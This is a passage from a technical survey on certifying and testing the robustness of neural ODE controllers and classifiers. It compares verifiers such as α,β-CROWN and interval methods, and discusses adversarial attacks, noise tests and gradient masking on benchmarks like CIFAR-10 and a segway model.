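The interval method has a clearer advantage in high dimensions. Harapanahalli and Coogan train one neural controller for a line of vehicles, each with a position, a velocity and an unknown error of up to 10% in its acceleration. Each vehicle has three constraints like those in the mass example. Setup and training take 43 seconds for 4 vehicles (8 state variables) and about 25 minutes for 28 vehicles (56 state variables). With 28 vehicles, the polytope has 168 faces, while a boundary grid with ten points in each direction would need about 10⁵⁵ points.

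### Dividing only where the bound fails

Branch and bound is a compromise between the fine grid and the single bound per face. It computes a bound over a large region and, if the bound is inconclusive, splits the region and tries again on each part. In the disc example with ε = 3.4, it would use very small boxes near (0.82, 0.58) and larger ones where the test passes easily.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this procedure with CROWN's linear bounds. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) applies it to an inverted pendulum with limited torque, subject to a disturbance of up to 10% of the maximum torque. The state has four entries, two for the pendulum and two for the neural controller's internal variables.

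The model moves in time steps of 0.01 seconds, so a state inside the set could jump over the boundary in one step, and checking only the boundary would miss this. The verifier therefore has to prove that, for every state with V ≤ c and every allowed disturbance, V ≤ c still holds after the step.

Junnarkar and colleagues compare this with linear matrix inequalities, a standard method that replaces each known nonlinearity, such as the sine in the pendulum's equation, with a range of possible behaviours. The areas are those of the certified sets projected onto the pendulum's angle and angular velocity.

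| Method | Certified area | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities | 0.16 | about 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, after training V | 10.8 | 36 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, after training V and the controller | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

The first two rows concern the same system and the same function V, so the 51-fold increase comes entirely from a more precise proof. For the last row, a search found counterexamples at every level of V whose set has an area above about 13.1, so the certified set covers at least 95% of the largest set this V can provide. The certificate also limits how strongly the disturbance affects the pendulum's motion, which invariance alone would not require.

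In a second experiment, an unknown mechanism can add or remove up to 25% of the control torque. This includes a motor up to 25% stronger or weaker than the model assumes. The certified area is 0.80 with linear matrix inequalities and 8.1 with branch and bound after training, which takes nearly two hours.

Two details slightly weaken the proof by Junnarkar and colleagues. They find the box that is supposed to contain the set {V ≤ c} by sampling and then adding a small margin, so the verifier never checks any part of the set that lies outside the box. They also exclude a small ball around the origin, because the verifier proves only strict inequalities. This exclusion matters little for invariance, since a state near the origin would have to jump a long way to leave the set, but it leaves the performance guarantee unproved inside the ball.

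### Curved sets for a given controller

All the methods so far can adjust the controller during training to make the proof easier, which a regulator approving a finished product cannot do. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for an invariant set without changing the controller.

One method extends the idea behind the parallelogram, which is a box in suitably chosen coordinates, by using an invertible neural network T to define coordinates that can be curved. The method fixes a cube in the new coordinates and trains T until one time step appears to map the cube into itself. α,β-CROWN then attempts to prove that it does. If the proof succeeds, the cube is invariant, and the inverse of T converts it into a curved invariant set in the original coordinates.

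Song and colleagues report that the method found a set for every test system, while a baseline adapted from a related problem found none. It was also significantly faster than the baseline on 40 of the 45 systems. But their model has no perturbations, so the proof shows only that the sets are invariant, not robustly invariant. Extending the proof to robust invariance would require adding the perturbation δ to the verifier's input and showing that one step maps the cube into itself for every allowed δ. The verifier would have to search a larger space, and some of the sets might fail the check.

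A failed verification attempt is not evidence that no invariant set exists. The verifier can return "unknown" if it reaches its time limit, and even a counterexample rules out only one choice of coordinates.

### Following trajectories instead

GAINS, a verifier for neural ODEs that Zeqiri and colleagues introduced in 2023, bounds trajectories instead of checking a condition on a boundary. An adaptive solver chooses its step sizes as it runs, so two versions of an image can produce different step sequences. GAINS restricts the solver to a discrete set of step sizes, collects the possible runs in a graph and propagates bounds through it.

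This approach can certify images for which S_y is not invariant, but the guarantee holds only up to the final time T, and the bounds can loosen with every step. For example, if a square of states rotates by 45 degrees and the verifier encloses the result in a new upright square, the width grows by a factor of √2. After eight such steps, the states are back where they began, but the enclosing square is 16 times as wide. Linear bounds reduce this effect because they represent how the coordinates depend on each other.

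The table compares the four methods that certify an invariant set in control. The times come from different systems and computers, so they indicate only rough scale.

| Method | What it proves | Reported cost | Where it loses precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | robust invariance of an ellipsoid, continuous time | 55 minutes for 3 state variables | boxes that are too coarse for a thin margin |
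| Harapanahalli and Coogan | robust invariance of a polytope, continuous time | 2.5 minutes for 3 state variables, 25 for 56 | one bound for each whole face, and a fixed shape |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | robust invariance and performance, discrete time | 32 minutes for 4 state variables | very little for a given V |
| Song and colleagues | invariance without perturbations, discrete time | less than the baseline on 40 of 45 systems | the need for coordinates in which the set is a cube |

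For a system with three or four state variables, it is well worth computing for an hour to get a set a hundred times as large. With 56 state variables, a boundary grid is impossible, and the interval method's smaller sets may be the best available.

### Model errors and software errors

A certificate is proved for particular equations, and the segway shows how easily these can be wrong. If the true denominator contains cos² φ, a proof for cos φ does not automatically apply, even though the difference is smaller than the 2% error allowed in the constant 24.7. The proof assumes that this constant has the same value in both accelerations, so varying the eleven constants may not reproduce a change from cos φ to cos² φ in only one of them.

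The verifier can also be wrong because computers round the results of arithmetic. In single precision, for example, 100,000,001 − 100,000,000 comes out as 0. If that number were an upper bound on dV/dt, the test would pass although the true value is 1. A rigorous verifier has to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Otherwise, the bounds should pass the test by a margin larger than the accumulated rounding error.

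In the segway example, Harapanahalli and Coogan's loss penalises any face bound that is not on the correct side of zero by at least 0.1. But training stops as soon as all the bounds have the correct sign, so the final margin can be smaller. Programming errors are harder to exclude. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, deducts points for wrong answers. Running a second, independent verifier on the same problem is a sensible precaution.

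### Discrete time steps

A continuous-time certificate can fail when the system moves in discrete steps. Under dz/dt = −10z, every interval [−r, r] is invariant. An Euler step of length 0.25 replaces z with z − 2.5z = −1.5z, which moves the state across zero and farther from it, so no interval [−r, r] with r > 0 is invariant under that step. Euler steps keep the state in [−r, r] only if they are no longer than 0.2.

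This can happen in a real machine as well as in a simulation. Suppose dz/dt = u, and a digital controller sets u = −10z every 0.25 seconds and holds it constant in between. The physical state is multiplied by −1.5 in each period. A proof that assumes continuous control would certify this system, although its state diverges from every starting value except zero.

The two conditions in the image classifier's projection layer also keep the scores on the simplex under Euler steps of up to 0.49. Proving that the label stays correct under such steps requires a separate argument, because a step could still carry the state across the boundary between two classes.

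A proof of invariance for Euler steps can carry over to continuous time. Suppose S is closed and convex and, for some step length Δt > 0, however large, z + Δt f(z, x + δ) lies in S for every z in S and every allowed δ. Since S is convex, the line segment from z to that point lies in S, so the velocity at z does not point out of S. By Nagumo's theorem, S is then robustly invariant in continuous time.

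Without convexity, invariance under Euler steps does not guarantee invariance in continuous time. If S consists of the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3], an Euler step can jump from one to the other, but the continuous state has to leave S to cross the gap. Junnarkar and colleagues use Euler steps, and the level sets of their trained V need not be convex, so their discrete-time result does not automatically apply to the real pendulum.

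Song and colleagues handle the time between steps by enlarging the set S. If the state is in S at every sample and can move at most a distance d before the next one, the continuous trajectory stays within d of S. With speeds of up to 2 and a period of 0.01, d is 0.02. The enlarged set must contain no unsafe states. Song and colleagues suggest that one can omit the enlargement in practice when the period is short enough, but the result is then an approximation. The argument also assumes that the step model is exact at the samples. If it is not, the proof must include the model's error as a perturbation at every step.

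## Testing against adversarial and noisy inputs

Unlike a certificate, a test covers only some of the allowed perturbations, so it can refute a claim of robust invariance but cannot prove it. One boundary state z and one allowed δ with ∇V · f(z, x + δ) > 0 refute the claim, because a state that starts at z leaves S at once under δ. A simulated trajectory that leaves S also refutes the claim if it leaves by more than the solver's numerical error. If a search finds no failure, a better search might still find one.

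### Searching with gradients

Random trials rarely hit the worst case, so researchers usually search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The method starts from an allowed perturbation δ. At each step, it computes how a measure of failure changes with each entry of δ, then moves δ slightly in the direction that increases that measure. If δ leaves the allowed set, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point, by shrinking δ to length ε for an ℓ2 bound or clipping each entry to [−ε, ε] for an ℓ∞ bound.

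In classification, δ is a change to the image, and the measure of failure is usually the training loss for the correct label. In control, the search can change both the starting state and the physical parameters, and the measure of failure can be how fast V rises.

The earlier disc example shows why a search in control should change both together. The unit disc under dz₁/dt = −z₁, dz₂/dt = −4z₂ + δ is robustly invariant only up to ε = 3.46, so a good attack should find a failure at ε = 3.6. On the boundary, V changes at the rate

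−2 − 6z₂² + 2z₂δ.

Without a perturbation, V falls most slowly at z₂ = 0. But δ has no effect on V there, so an attack that first picks the state where V falls most slowly and then the worst δ for that state finds nothing.

Suppose a joint search starts at z₂ = 0.5 and δ = 0, and each step changes z₂ by 0.05 and δ by 0.36, in whichever direction raises the rate. After ten steps the search reaches z₂ = 0.5 and δ = 3.6, where V rises at a rate of 0.1. Two steps later it reaches the maximum rate, 0.16, at z₂ = 0.6. If the search instead starts at z₂ = 0 and δ = 0, both gradients are zero, so it never moves. It then returns a rate of −2, which looks like a comfortable margin. Attacks therefore often restart from several random points.

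The result of PGD also depends on the step size, the number of steps and the measure of failure. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces this dependence. It runs several different attacks that need no manual tuning and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. One of these attacks, Square, uses only the network's outputs, so it can succeed where gradients are useless.

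### The segway under attack

Huang and colleagues test their segway controllers from 1,000 starting states in the ellipsoid. They use 100 PGD steps to jointly choose these states and the errors in the eleven constants, each at most 2%, to violate the invariance condition as strongly as possible. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that stay in the set, first without these errors and then with them.

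| Controller | Correct constants | Attacked constants | Certified invariant | Certified robustly invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust LQR | 96.2 | 92.8 | no | no |
| Robust MBP | 94.3 | 93.6 | no | no |
| Neural, standard training | 58.0 | 50.4 | no | no |
| Neural, basic Lyapunov training | 90.2 | 52.6 | no | no |
| Basic, with boundary sampling | 100 | 68.9 | yes | no |
| Basic, with adversarial training | 100 | 97.8 | yes | no |
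| Basic, with both | 100 | 100 | yes | yes |

The first two rows are baselines from robust control. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of the state's deviation and the control effort. Its robust version allows for uncertainty in the model. Robust MBP, by Donti and colleagues (2020), is a neural controller with a stability guarantee for a family of disturbed linear models.

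Both baselines perform only slightly worse under attack, but some of their trajectories leave the set even when the constants are correct. A stable system can leave a given set before it settles, so this does not contradict a stability guarantee. The paper does not specify which ellipsoid it uses for the baselines. If it is the one Huang and colleagues trained with their final controller, the comparison favours that controller.

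Wherever the table lacks a certificate, the test found trajectories that leave the set, so the missing certificates reflect real failures of invariance rather than weak proofs. This close agreement between the verifier and the test is easier to achieve with three state variables, because dividing the boundary into very small boxes is still computationally feasible.

The attack picks starting states that are likely to fail, so the percentages are not probabilities of safe operation. A segway in normal use should stay in the set more often, and one that leaves the ellipsoid does not necessarily fall over. Because the starting states are not chosen at random, the perfect score in the last row does not support the statistical bound that 1,000 independent random trials would give. The guarantee for that controller comes from the certificate.

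### What each part of the training adds

The basic method, which Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues introduced in 2022 as LyaNet, samples states uniformly and minimises the average of a hinge loss:

max(0, ∇V · f(z, x) + κ).

Here the margin κ is the minimum rate at which V should fall. If κ = 0.2, a state at which V falls at a rate of 0.5 adds nothing to the loss, while one at which V falls at a rate of 0.05 adds 0.15. Training therefore concentrates on states that don't meet this margin.

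Invariance depends only on the boundary, but uniform sampling places most points elsewhere. Huang and colleagues instead sample near the boundary of the current ellipsoid, which moves during training as the matrix P changes. With this change alone, every tested trajectory stays in the set when the constants are correct, and the verifier can certify ordinary invariance. Training takes 3.3 seconds instead of 1.5. But the controller trained only with the correct constants, and almost a third of its trajectories leave the set under attack.

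Adversarial training adds the missing perturbations by running a short attack at each training step. The attack searches for changes to the state and the constants that make V rise as fast as possible, and the controller is then trained on the result. This raises the share of trajectories that stay in the set under attack from 52.6% to 97.8%, and training takes 67.7 seconds. About 22 of the 1,000 trajectories still leave the set, probably because uniform sampling provides too few states near the boundary. Only the combination of both techniques produces a robust certificate.

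These percentages are averages over three training runs. The controller with adversarial training alone differs from the combined method by 2.2 percentage points. Its standard deviation is 0.3 points, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

### The gap between attack and proof in image classification

In image classification, the attack changes only the image, because every trajectory starts with equal scores for all classes. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results from Huang and colleagues (2022–23) for an ℓ2 bound of 0.141. The first row shows an earlier type of network whose output is the equilibrium of a system. The last two rows use adaptive sampling, which gradually shifts the training states from the whole simplex to the region of the correct class.

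| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-MonDeq | 66.66 | 50.51 | below 7.37 |
| Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| LyaNet with a Lipschitz limit | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| LyaNet with adaptive sampling | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
| Full FI-ODE | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

Huang and colleagues use AutoAttack on their own models and PGD on the earlier network. Since AutoAttack is usually stronger, the table may overstate the earlier network's robustness.

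The last two columns give lower and upper bounds on the true share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. That share is between 42.27% and 67.45% for the full FI-ODE and between 0% and 74.81% for LyaNet with adaptive sampling, so the table does not show which of the two is more robust.

An image can fall into this gap because the attack missed a perturbation that changes its label, or because the proof used bounds that were too loose, and both can happen in the same set of results. Even a perfect attack and exact bounds would leave an image in the gap if its label is safe but S_y is not invariant, because no attack on the image can then succeed and no proof of invariance can exist.

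Loose bounds account for at least part of the gap in these results. For the same FI-ODE network, CROWN certified more images than the looser Lipschitz bounds did. LyaNet with adaptive sampling has no limit on its Lipschitz constant, so its bounds are probably too loose to certify any images. Its certified accuracy of 0% is therefore weak evidence that it is fragile.

On MNIST, the gap between FI-ODE's adversarial and certified accuracy widens as the perturbations grow. When ε rises from 0.1 to 0.2, adversarial accuracy falls only from 99.09% to 98.83%, while certified accuracy falls from 95.75% to 81.65%. A proof that becomes less precise for larger perturbations would explain this, but so could a weak attack.

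An attack on the boundary condition could narrow down the cause by searching over boundary states and perturbations together, as in the segway test. If the search found an allowed perturbation for which V_y rises at some boundary state, S_y would not be robustly invariant, even if the label never changed, and better bounds could not certify that image.

### Random noise and the worst case

Noise tests add random perturbations instead of searching for harmful ones, and in high dimensions random perturbations usually change a classifier's output much less than the worst ones do. Suppose a classifier computes a linear score w · x, where x has d dimensions. A perturbation of length ε can change this score by up to ε‖w‖, if it points along w. The typical change in a random direction is ε‖w‖/√d. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, this is about 55 times smaller than the maximum.

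Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in each of an image's d colour values has a length of about s√d, so a length of 0.141 corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.65 grey levels. Nobody would notice such noise, and it would barely change a linear classifier's output. An attack of the same length can change the output much more, because it can lie entirely in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive.

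Suppose an attack of length ε/2 is enough to change the label. For random noise of length ε to have the same effect, half its length would have to lie in the direction of the attack, which is about 28 times the typical amount. No feasible number of random trials would produce such noise, so the classifier would pass every noise test without being robust.

Experiments show a similar difference. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) test neural ODEs on FashionMNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing. Their more robust model classifies 85% of the images correctly under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 26% under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03. The attack's perturbation is smaller, with a Euclidean length of at most 0.84, compared with about 2.8 for the noise.

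In a neural ODE, the dynamics can widen this difference. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) measures sensitivity by the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent λ. Over a time T, a tiny perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of e^(λT). With λ = 0.2 and T = 10, this factor is 7.4. If perturbations in all other directions keep their length, a random perturbation in 3,072 dimensions typically grows by less than 1%.

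By the same calculation, a random perturbation in two dimensions grows more than fivefold. Kuehn and Wöhrer use two-dimensional data, which makes the dynamics easy to plot but hides most of the difference between random noise and adversarial attacks.

Random tests of physical parameters can also miss failures. If the worst case requires all eleven segway constants to be in the most harmful tenth of their ranges, independent uniform draws will produce it once in 10¹¹ trials on average. Failures appear much sooner if one or two constants matter most, but simulations from ordinary starting states may still never reach the part of the boundary where f points outward.

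A noise test estimates how often a system fails under a particular kind of noise. This rate may be the most useful figure for a camera in the rain. But robust invariance allows no failures within the bound, however rare, so passing a noise test cannot prove it.

### When gradients mislead an attack

PGD can miss harmful perturbations because the gradient may not point towards them, a problem called gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin s, and a network outputs tanh(100s) instead of s. At s = 0.1, the output is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. The computed gradient is then zero, and PGD does not move. But the label still changes when s crosses zero, so the network is no more robust than before.

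Stable neural ODEs may seem more robust to gradient-based attacks than they are, because their dynamics shrink differences between states, and the gradients shrink with them. Yifei Huang, Yaodong Yu and colleagues (not the FI-ODE group) raised this issue in 2022 in *Adversarial robustness of stabilized neural ODE might be from obfuscated gradients*. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, by De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), describes the Huang and Yu group's architecture as provably stable and somewhat robust without adversarial training. As the title of the 2022 paper suggests, that robustness may partly reflect a failure of the attack.

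One check for gradient masking is to create perturbations on another network and apply them to the one under test. These transferred attacks normally do less damage than direct ones, since they use the wrong network's gradients. If they do more damage, the direct attack is not working properly. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03, Zakwan and colleagues' model keeps an accuracy of 64.9% under direct PGD and 89.3% under transferred PGD. This is evidence against masking, though a transferred attack can also be weak for other reasons.

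Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) find the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*. They compare LyaNet with Proj-NODE, which projects the dynamics to make them stable, and with their own Zubov-Net. The table shows accuracy when the attack can change each colour value by up to 16/255.

| Attack | Information it uses | LyaNet (%) | Proj-NODE (%) | Zubov-Net (%) |
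|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.34 | 90.03 | 91.29 |
| PGD, 10 steps | gradients of the tested model | 55.16 | 56.77 | 59.37 |
| VNI | gradients of other models | 22.87 | 19.70 | 23.11 |
| Square | outputs of the tested model | 16.15 | 16.89 | 24.91 |
| AutoAttack | several attacks combined | 4.32 | 3.31 | 6.84 |

VNI and Square reduce accuracy far more than PGD does, although neither uses the tested model's gradients. The PGD figures therefore greatly overstate the robustness of all three models. Two other results for Zubov-Net also suggest this. Doubling the bound from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers its accuracy under PGD by only 0.57 percentage points, and FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, reduces its accuracy more than ten steps of PGD do, to 53.77%.

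Stable dynamics cannot be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues also test ResNet-18, a standard residual network without a neural ODE. Its accuracy is 51.97% under PGD but only 6.90% under Jitter, another iterative gradient attack. The PGD settings may therefore be part of the cause. Zubov-Net classifies only 6.84% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, although the PGD result alone would suggest that it resists most attacks of this size.

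With an adaptive solver, a small change to the image can also change the number of time steps. A gradient computed for one sequence of steps does not account for this jump. If the gradient comes from solving a second differential equation backwards in time, that solve adds numerical error.

The solver's error tolerance can also differ between the attack and the test. De Marinis and colleagues cite work by Carrara, Caldelli and others in which robustness improves when the tolerance is looser at test time than in training. The attacker typically uses the training tolerance, so some of the improvement may come from attacking a slightly different computation from the one being tested. In a fair test, the attacker uses the deployed model's exact solver settings, then repeats the attack with fixed steps to see whether the result changes.

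### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly improve accuracy under noise, but their results under strong attacks are much weaker. Zubov-Net learns one Lyapunov function for each class and uses these functions as the classifier. Training is meant to make the region each function describes match the states that actually flow to that class's equilibrium. Luo and colleagues report that Zubov-Net averages 78.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across eight kinds of image corruption, including blur and changes in contrast, compared with 74.38% for an ordinary neural ODE and 73.67% for ResNet-18.

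Luo and colleagues also derive a radius within which the label cannot change. The proof assumes that the mismatch between the two kinds of region is zero at every state. Training only reduces the mismatch at sampled states, so the radius is not a certificate for the trained network.

Adversarial training helps more against AutoAttack than stability does. Luo and colleagues' four adversarially trained models, including a version of Zubov-Net, keep between 12.25% and 25.81% accuracy at the same ℓ∞ bound of 16/255. These figures are not comparable with FI-ODE's 67.45%, because the ℓ∞ bound allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3.5, about 25 times the ℓ2 bound in the FI-ODE test.

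A stronger pull towards the equilibrium does not necessarily improve robustness. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues relax the training condition so that the Lyapunov function can fall faster. Its average rate of change goes from −0.4 to −0.8, but accuracy on clean inputs drops from 90.74% to 89.81%. Accuracy also drops under all ten kinds of noise and attack in that comparison.

Zakwan and colleagues encourage contraction instead, by penalising convolution filters that could let trajectories move apart. They train each model with ten random seeds and report these average accuracies:

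| Perturbation | MNIST, ordinary (%) | MNIST, contractive (%) | FashionMNIST, ordinary (%) | FashionMNIST, contractive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 | 88 | 88 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 65 | 94 | 75 | 85 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 37 | 62 | 35 | 55 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ bound 0.03 | 36 | 66 | 11 | 26 |

The improvement is large and comes with no loss of clean accuracy, but contraction may not be its main cause. The neural ODE runs for only 0.1 units of time. Zakwan and colleagues choose a contraction rate of 2, for which the guaranteed reduction in differences over that time is less than a fifth. They also find that accuracy on MNIST hardly changes when they vary the rate from 0.1 to 15, although the guaranteed reduction at a rate of 0.1 is at most 1%. The penalty also discourages large filter weights, which could by itself make the network less sensitive.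 A comparison with an ordinary weight penalty would help separate the two effects.

Full contraction can reduce accuracy, so De Marinis and colleagues allow perturbations to grow by a limited factor. If the one-sided Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is at most a, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(aT) over time T. Their algorithm looks for the smallest change to the weight matrix that achieves a chosen value of a. They report that networks trained this way resist attacks better than conventionally trained ones on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

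Kuehn and Wöhrer penalise large Lyapunov exponents during training. In one example, the two classes are interlocking crescents of points, and the trajectories run for ten units of time. When they apply the penalty to the whole run, the exponents fall almost everywhere, but the classification hardly changes because the final layer compensates for the weaker dynamics. Smaller exponents alone therefore do not make the classifier more robust.

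When Kuehn and Wöhrer apply the penalty only to the first two units of time, the model still separates the classes, and the strip in which it is undecided becomes wider. They regard this as an improvement in adversarial robustness, partly because low confidence can make attacks easier to detect. But a wider strip does not necessarily mean that the decision boundary is further from the data. A perturbation that crosses the boundary still changes the label, even if the model is less confident.
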